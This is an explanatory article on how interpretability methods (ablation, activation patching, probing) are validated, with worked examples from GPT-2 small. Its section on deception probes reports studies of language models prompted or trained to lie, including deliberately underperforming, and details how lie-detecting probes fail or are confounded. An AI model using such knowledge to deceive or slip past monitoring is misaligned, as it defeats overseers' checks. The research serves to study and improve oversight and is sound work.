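# How ablation, activation patching and probing of neural networks are validated

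## What ablation, patching and probing measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can record the intermediate numbers in its calculation, change some of them and rerun the rest. Researchers mostly use three methods. In ablation, they replace the output of one part with a value that carries no information about the current input. In activation patching, they replace it with the output that the same part gave on a different input. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's intermediate numbers, without changing those numbers.

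Researchers use experiments like these to make statements such as "this part of the network copies names". Each of the three methods can lead them to think a part does a job it does not do, or to miss a job it does.

A part of a neural network is usually called a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, which is the list of numbers it produces on a given input. The definition doesn't specify a size, so a component can be a single neuron or a whole layer.

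### How a transformer computes

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

Between tokens and logits, the network keeps a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process in this way. The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, and every later component reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. Each layer does this in two stages: several attention heads work in parallel, and then an MLP block (a small conventional neural network) works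 on the result. For a layer with twelve heads, leaving out a rescaling step before each stage:

x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here x is the residual stream, each h is a head and m is the MLP block. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits.

Attention heads move information between positions, while an MLP block works on one position at a time. A head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and researchers say that it "attends to" the tokens with large weights. It then adds a weighted mix of information from all these positions to the stream at the current position. One calculation determines where a head takes information from, and a separate one determines what it copies.

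Because the components' outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one without changing the others in that layer. But every later component receives the altered sum, so its own output may change too. The final measurement therefore combines the original component's contribution with the effect of these later changes, which causes much of the trouble with ablation and patching.

### Indirect object identification

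*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied one narrow skill in GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with its indirect object. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, which is tiny by current standards. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". To get this right, the model has to favour the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice.

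The score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this score because a component that only increases the probability of names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels in the subtraction.

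The task has become the standard test case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, calls it the most replicated task in the literature on finding circuits.

### What goes in and what comes out

To ablate a component, the experimenter runs the network on a set of prompts and replaces the component's activation with another value, such as zero or the component's average activation over many prompts. The network then finishes its calculation with the replacement in place. The ablation effect is the resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over the prompts. If the average falls from 3.56 to 2.56, the effect is one logit.

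Activation patching needs pairs of prompts. The clean input produces the behaviour, as the sentence about Mary and John does. The corrupted input is a close relative that does not, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no name is the right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three forward passes in an experiment, a forward pass being one run from input to logits. In practice that means one run on each input, and then a third run on one of them in which the experimenter overwrites the chosen activation with the one saved from the other. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising, and it shows what breaks the behaviour. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it shows what restores it. For denoising, researchers often express the result as a share of the gap between the two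 ordinary runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The patching score is calculated from logit differences between the same two names. A score of zero means that the patch did nothing, and one means that it restored the full clean logit difference. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) patched GPT-2 small using prompt pairs that differed only in the names. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) scored 1.02 when patched alone. Head 10.7 had a negative score, which means that patching it moved the logit difference further from its clean value.

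The same procedure works outside language. Cirillo and colleagues saved an activation from the first block of a sound-classification network as it processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it while the network processed the sound of rain. The logit for the vacuum cleaner class rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's classification changed.

Activation patching measures only the effects of the difference between the two inputs. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it does not detect components that handle what both inputs have in common. Ablation is less specific, since it changes the output if the activation mattered for any reason.

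To probe a network, an experimenter runs it on many inputs, saves the activations at one place, labels each input with the property of interest, trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation, and reports the classifier's accuracy (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). On the task above, a probe might read the residual stream at the end of the sentence and predict which name occurred twice. The experimenter does not intervene on the network or use it again after saving the activations, so the accuracy does not measure what the network does with the information. The accuracy also depends on the choice of classifier and dataset, as well as on the network.

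### The circuit of 26 heads

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later components. A few late heads had a large direct effect on the logits, and three of them, 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, raised the score. These three heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers passed a name through each head's copying matrix, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers, then looked for the components that influenced them, and repeated the process back through the network. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's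 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | Mark the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads' record |
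| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that mark to the end of the sentence, so that the name movers give "John" (the subject, S) little weight |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the last group of heads unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The group consists of the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the ablation, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers without ablation.

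*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) considers this circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because researchers worked it out by hand and ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones. This makes it a good reference point, but its labels come from the same family of tools that researchers now use it to check.

### A ladder of claims

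Someone who says that head 9.9 "does" indirect object identification could mean any of five things.

1. It carries information: its activation reveals the right name. A probe tests this.
2. It affects the output: changing its activation changes the logit difference. Any ablation or patch tests this.
3. It is necessary: the behaviour fails without it. Ablation and noising bear on this.
4. It is sufficient: it can produce the behaviour with the rest of the network removed or corrupted. Denoising bears on this.
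5. It is specific: it matters more for this task than for others. No measurement on a single task can show that, so the experimenter has to repeat the intervention on other tasks and compare.

Necessity and sufficiency are on the same rung of the ladder because neither implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser ladder with three rungs, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what is correlated with what, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened on the same input under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next.

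Information can be present in a model without determining its answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's last layer identified the right candidate with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance, on trials where the model picked the wrong one.

A component can also affect the output without being necessary. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular names. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, in the direction expected from the names they responded to. The model still got 98% of the test prompts right when fifteen of them were ablated together.

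Researchers disagree about how strictly to define "necessary". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and names ablation as the test. Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity concerns what would have happened on a specific input with the rest of the network suitably held fixed, which an average drop over many prompts does not establish. They are right about the logic, but few experiments could meet their standard. An ablation usually supports only the weaker claim that performance fell by a certain amount on average, on the prompts tested and with the other components free to respond.

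As Heimersheim and Nanda note, an activation saved from a clean run already reflects the clean work of every earlier layer. Patching head 9.9 therefore brings in the results of the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads along with the head's own work, so its recovery of 1.02 does not mean that the head is sufficient to do the task alone.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still identified indirect objects well after they ablated any single MLP block except the first. The first block therefore passes a test of necessity for this task, but it may well pass the same test for many other tasks. If so, its role is not specific to indirect objects, and the ablation result is little help in explaining how the model identifies them.

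Published claims often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They sorted claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so the result is a rough measure of wording and only weak evidence of how many findings are wrong.

### False attributions and missed roles

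A false attribution credits a component with a role it does not have. Sometimes the component matters but its label is wrong. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 of another small model, Pythia-160M, a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) checked this on 150 pieces of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. At other times the score is misleading. A patch that damages the network indiscriminately tends to lower the logit of whichever answer had the higher logit in the corrupted run, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored something.

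The GPT-2 small circuit may contain false attributions too. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by at most 0.02 logits. A backup head's effect should grow when the heads it backs up are ablated. Wang and colleagues used a different kind of ablation and measured only direct effects on the logits, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but the "backup" label looks doubtful for those three heads.

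The opposite error is a missed role, where the component does the job but the measurement doesn't show it. Someone who knew only that ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference by 5% would conclude that they hardly matter. The same can happen with a single head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring head 9.9's clean activation in the corrupted run added 2.58 logits, the largest effect of any head, while corrupting it in the clean run removed only 0.29, the twelfth largest.

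The two errors call for different caution. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues that a failed test supports only the verdict "not established", because the component may act by a route that the test did not cover. A positive result, he says, has to beat a control that leaves out the thing under study but otherwise matches the real measurement as closely as the set-up allows. Because no match is perfect, he also asks experimenters to check and report any remaining differences. His own experiments show why a close match matters. He planted a hint at a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions and tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer drew on the hint. In one model, he found a direction (a fixed pattern across the activation's numbers) that tracked the hint closely, and intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of a comparable random direction.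 But a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

Validating one of these methods means measuring how often it credits a component with a role it doesn't have, how often it misses a real role, and how both rates depend on conditions. Both rates matter because a method that credits every component will never miss a role. Measuring them requires cases where the answer is known independently, including cases where there is nothing to find. Patching results hold only for the kind of prompts that produced them, and error rates measured in one network with one replacement value may not hold in another network or with another value.

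## Probes: whether information is present and whether it is used

A probe tests whether a component's activation carries some piece of information, which is the weakest of the five claims on the ladder. High accuracy alone doesn't establish this claim, because some of the accuracy may come from the probe's own learning or from another property of the input that correlates with the labels. A network can also carry information that it never uses.

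### Fitting a linear probe

Most probes are linear. For a probe on the indirect object task, each of several thousand prompts supplies a vector h of 768 numbers (the residual stream at the last token, after some chosen layer) and a label, say 1 if the repeated name was the first one mentioned and 0 if it was the second. A standard fitting procedure, logistic regression, searches for 768 weights w and an offset b that bring

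p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for prompts labelled 1 and close to 0 for the rest. The term w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The weights therefore define a direction among the activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it. Finally, the experimenter freezes the weights and measures accuracy on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

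The held-out prompts are essential, because a probe with 768 weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when there are only a few hundred prompts. But they don't expose a probe that relies on a quirk they share with the training prompts. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the position of the target object. If the target in every training scene was a red mug, the probe may have learned only to locate red mugs, and it would do just as well on held-out scenes with the same mug. The paper's term for success on such data is "weak decodability".

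### Control tasks

A probe trained to label words with their part of speech could score well even if the network had computed nothing about grammar. Activations usually reveal the input word, so the probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the real tags are, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

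selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers instead of attention.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

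The large MLP gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and could memorise far more. On a second task, finding which word in the sentence each word depends on, an MLP did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network, such as which layer better represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

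Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that subtracting control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy compares two rather different kinds of problem. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution there is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a long list takes more bits to describe, so it scores worse even if its accuracy is the same, and the experimenter doesn't have to tune its size by hand.

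Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around whichever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations saved while a model wrote out its reasoning, to predict which activations would work when patched. Patches from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, so their predictions relied on more than position.

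### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions it relied on from the activations. For a single direction ŵ of length one, the removal is

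h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

which leaves everything at right angles to ŵ unchanged. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and carried on until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they passed the stripped activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Removing hundreds of directions could hurt any network, so they also measured the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

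| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly with nothing removed. The random directions matter most in the top row, where they account for about 38 of the 82 points lost. In the bottom row, the probe found phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal across the six properties they tested.

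Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely retain the information in the last one. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these runs. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. This small difference suggests that BERT does use phrase starts when the word is hidden.

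Removing one property can also unintentionally remove others that share its directions. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words. This was probably because removing those relations had taken out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, along with much other information.

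Removing just one direction can remove too little, because the same information may lie along several directions and the network can still use the rest. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a fresh probe after the removal to see whether the property is still decodable. In its tests, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy more than removing any of 200 random directions along which the activations varied about as much. The direction clearly affected the output, but the property was still decodable afterwards, so the drop in accuracy did not measure how much the network needed the property.

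It is tempting to skip the intervention and read the important directions off the probe's weights. Several recent results count against this.

- *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a model's mistakes on medical questions into three kinds, using two sets of directions. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but they pointed in quite different directions. Accuracy could not show which set to intervene on.
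- Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe down into features from a sparse autoencoder. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not reliably the ones that drove the model's behaviour.
- Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used linear probes to predict whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's score for an answer. The predictions had the right sign in only 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions from the gradient, which is how fast the network's output changes as the activation changes, were right in 91 to 97%.

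Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to the data. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions, so they provide no evidence about what happens when an experimenter moves the activations in other directions. Their probes also read only the last position, while the ablations changed the feature at nearly every position. This may partly explain why the probes did worse than chance.

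An intervention's lack of effect also needs careful interpretation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe perfectly recovered whether an answer was true, but adding small amounts of the probe's direction to the residual stream did not change how often one model told the truth to a "rival". That model never told a rival the truth even without the intervention, so the experiment could have detected only an increase.

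### Probes for deception

Much current work on probes aims to detect when a language model is lying. A widely copied recipe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains how it works. The experimenter tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserts the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens of the reply so that it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. On a new reply, it averages its scores over the tokens and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold.

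These labels are easy to produce because they record only the instruction, so nobody has to judge whether the model lied. But the probe may learn to recognise something about the instruction instead of deception.

The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which calculated the threshold for flagging a reply from the scores of single tokens instead of the averages for whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

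Probes can perform much worse on data unlike their training set. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes for Google's Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. A probe trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained with the standard recipe averaged 0.689. It scored 0.374 on one dataset, where the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned, so it usually rated honest replies there as more deceptive than lies. Across 2,000 variants of the probe that the researchers trained, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7%.

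Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found evidence that probes may instead be detecting the prompt. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther, and tested whether probes could tell its false answers from the true ones it gave as a normal assistant. Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe did fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt alone. When the researchers placed both answers after the character prompt, the score dropped to 0.438.

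In another test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The same probe scored 0.170, so it mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception had failed on the original role-play data. Such probes therefore at least partly track whether the model is following instructions.

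Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included questions where following the instructions meant answering falsely. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt, which is good evidence that better training data helps. But passing known tests does not guarantee that a probe will work under other conditions. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for misleading correlations almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

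A probe for lying can also score well by detecting how a reply is worded. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied replies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open models. In one part, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this part were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the network's activations.

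The researchers therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They built directions by subtracting a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive roles, and compared them with 1,000 random directions. On Llama and Qwen, the three main role-play directions scored within the range covering 95% of the random ones. Another direction, built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This result is more promising, but the lies and the honest replies answered different questions, so their topics may have helped.

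In all of these tests, researchers prompted the models to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained models to lie about hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at maths. The standard recipe's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and of honest replies classified correctly) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, which is nearly chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still scored lies above honest replies fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them.

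### Why a trustworthy test set is hard to build

A probe may also score badly because the labels are wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the usual rule for labeling the Liars' Bench data it used, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The rule assumes that the model still believes the right answer when it gives the wrong one.

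Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can fail. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

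Role-play also makes it doubtful whether a model is being deceptive. When Gemini was told that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, it assured him that all was well, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. It seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues also distinguish planned deception from reflexes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. A detector for planned deception could be right not to flag such a case, but the test would count this as a failure.

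Some labels are wrong for simpler reasons. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers in a part of Liars' Bench where models are pressured to answer hazardous questions wrongly. The checker disagreed with the answer marked correct for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. These aren't error rates, because the checker also makes mistakes, but the gap is large enough to affect a comparison between probes.

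From the models they had trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues kept only replies in which the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. This makes the labels more reliable, but it selects for lies that are visible in the reasoning. That is partly why a second model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, because researchers need some other way of detecting a lie before they can prove that a model is lying. The test set therefore excludes lies that no existing method can detect, which are the ones for which a new detector would be most useful.

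### When a probe only has to detect

Someone who uses a probe only to detect lying can reply that most of the evidence about causal use is irrelevant. If the probe's direction reliably accompanies lying, it doesn't matter whether removing that direction would change what the model writes. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about interrogation, which works, when it does, because liars tend to be stressed, even though people can lie without being stressed. They allow that a useful internal signal could be a mere "side product" of deception.

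The reply is sound, but it makes tests on new data more important. A by-product of lying can stop accompanying lying when the prompts change or further training alters the model, which may explain the failures under role-play and on trained liars. Evidence that the model uses the signal would give some protection, because if a model could not lie without the signal, a probe that read it would be hard to evade. None of the deception probes described here has been shown to read a signal that the model needs in order to lie.

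How accurate a lie detector must be depends on how people use it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can serve as one auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, even a probe that responds to general misbehaviour could be useful, as long as other checks follow. They consider the strong hope far out of reach, and results at strict thresholds support this view. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, each of the six detectors they compared missed more than half of the lies on all four models.

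## Choosing the replacement value, the corrupted input and the metric

Ablation and patching, unlike probing, change the network's computation, so the experimenter has to choose a value to replace the original activation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The components that read the output process zero like any other number. Patching also needs a corrupted input, and both methods need a metric. Any of these choices can change which components look important.

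### Four kinds of ablation

Let A(x) be a component's activation on input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x after the experimenter sets that activation to a. X and X′ are inputs drawn independently at random from the task's prompts, and E is the average over such draws.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing to the residual stream? |
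| Mean | a = E[A(X′)] | What happens if its output stops varying with the input? |
| Resample | a = A(X′) | What happens if it responds to some other input? |
| Optimal | a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the network do without information from this component? |

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The loss L compares the ablated network's output with the original output M(X). For L they use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. They measure a component's importance by the average loss after ablating it.

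None of the four replacements depends on the current input. In noising, however, the corrupted prompt usually shares most of its words with the clean one, so the patched activation can still carry useful information about the clean prompt.

Suppose a component outputs 10 on every input and feeds a unit that computes max(0, x − 9). The unit always outputs 1. Mean ablation replaces 10 with 10 and changes nothing, and the same goes for resample and optimal ablation. Zero ablation changes the unit's output from 1 to 0, so a component that carries no information about the input looks important. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the general case by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Zero ablation correctly shows that the unit needs a constant 10 from somewhere, but it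 is misleading evidence that the component computes something.

If the component outputs 0 on half the inputs and 20 on the other half, the unit outputs 0 or 11, and the four ablations give different results. Each error is the average squared difference from the unit's original output.

| Ablation | Replacement | Unit's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 50.5 |
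| Resample | 0 or 20 at random | 0 or 11 | 60.5 |
| Optimal | 14.5 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

All four remove the same information. Losing it makes an error of at least 30.25 unavoidable, and any error above that comes from the replacement value the experimenter chose. Li and Janson call the unavoidable part deletion and the excess "spoofing". Spoofing may make the network respond as it would to a different input, or it may give the network a combination of signals that never occurred in training. With KL divergence, the excess has no upper limit. A network that loses the information it needs to choose between two equally likely answers can give each a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If resampling makes it give the wrong answer a probability of one, the loss is infinite.

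Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement when the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error. Here the unit's cut-off at 9 makes the response nonlinear. The component also never outputs its average value, 10.

### How optimal ablation changes importance scores

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. There is no formula for the optimal constant, so experimenters search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves.

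Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The methods they compared include noising with prompts that replace the original names with random, distinct ones.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
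| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Noising | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation is avoidable. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from noising. Optimal ablation and noising give nearly the same loss for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as large under noising, so the two methods must differ greatly on a few components. The correlations measure only how well the methods agree, because nobody knows the true importance of each component.

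A lower score could also understate a component's importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that the search may find a constant that makes the network solve the task by a route it doesn't normally use. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup name movers for this task, so the risk seems real. A large effect under optimal ablation is therefore strong evidence that the network needs the component's information, while a small effect is weaker evidence that the component has no role.

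The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. *Through the Looking Glass* found that zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven points of each other when it removed selected components, but the results differed much more when it kept those components and replaced everything else.

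By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* reports that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in pilot tests on reasoning models. Its main experiments use zero ablation, and the paper treats a large effect as evidence only that the heads are necessary "under complete removal". This caution is right, because the groups may differ mainly in their constant outputs.

The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over indirect object prompts keeps what those prompts share, such as a signal that the next word should be a name, while an average over ordinary text would remove much of that signal too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with averages over the task's corrupted inputs, which is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on the replacement.

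### Off-distribution activations

An off-distribution activation is an internal state unlike those the network produces on ordinary inputs. The later components were not trained on such states, so their response may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching individual coordinates of an activation will usually, eventually, produce activations outside the network's natural ones. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from an activation at (r, 0) and the second from one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc.

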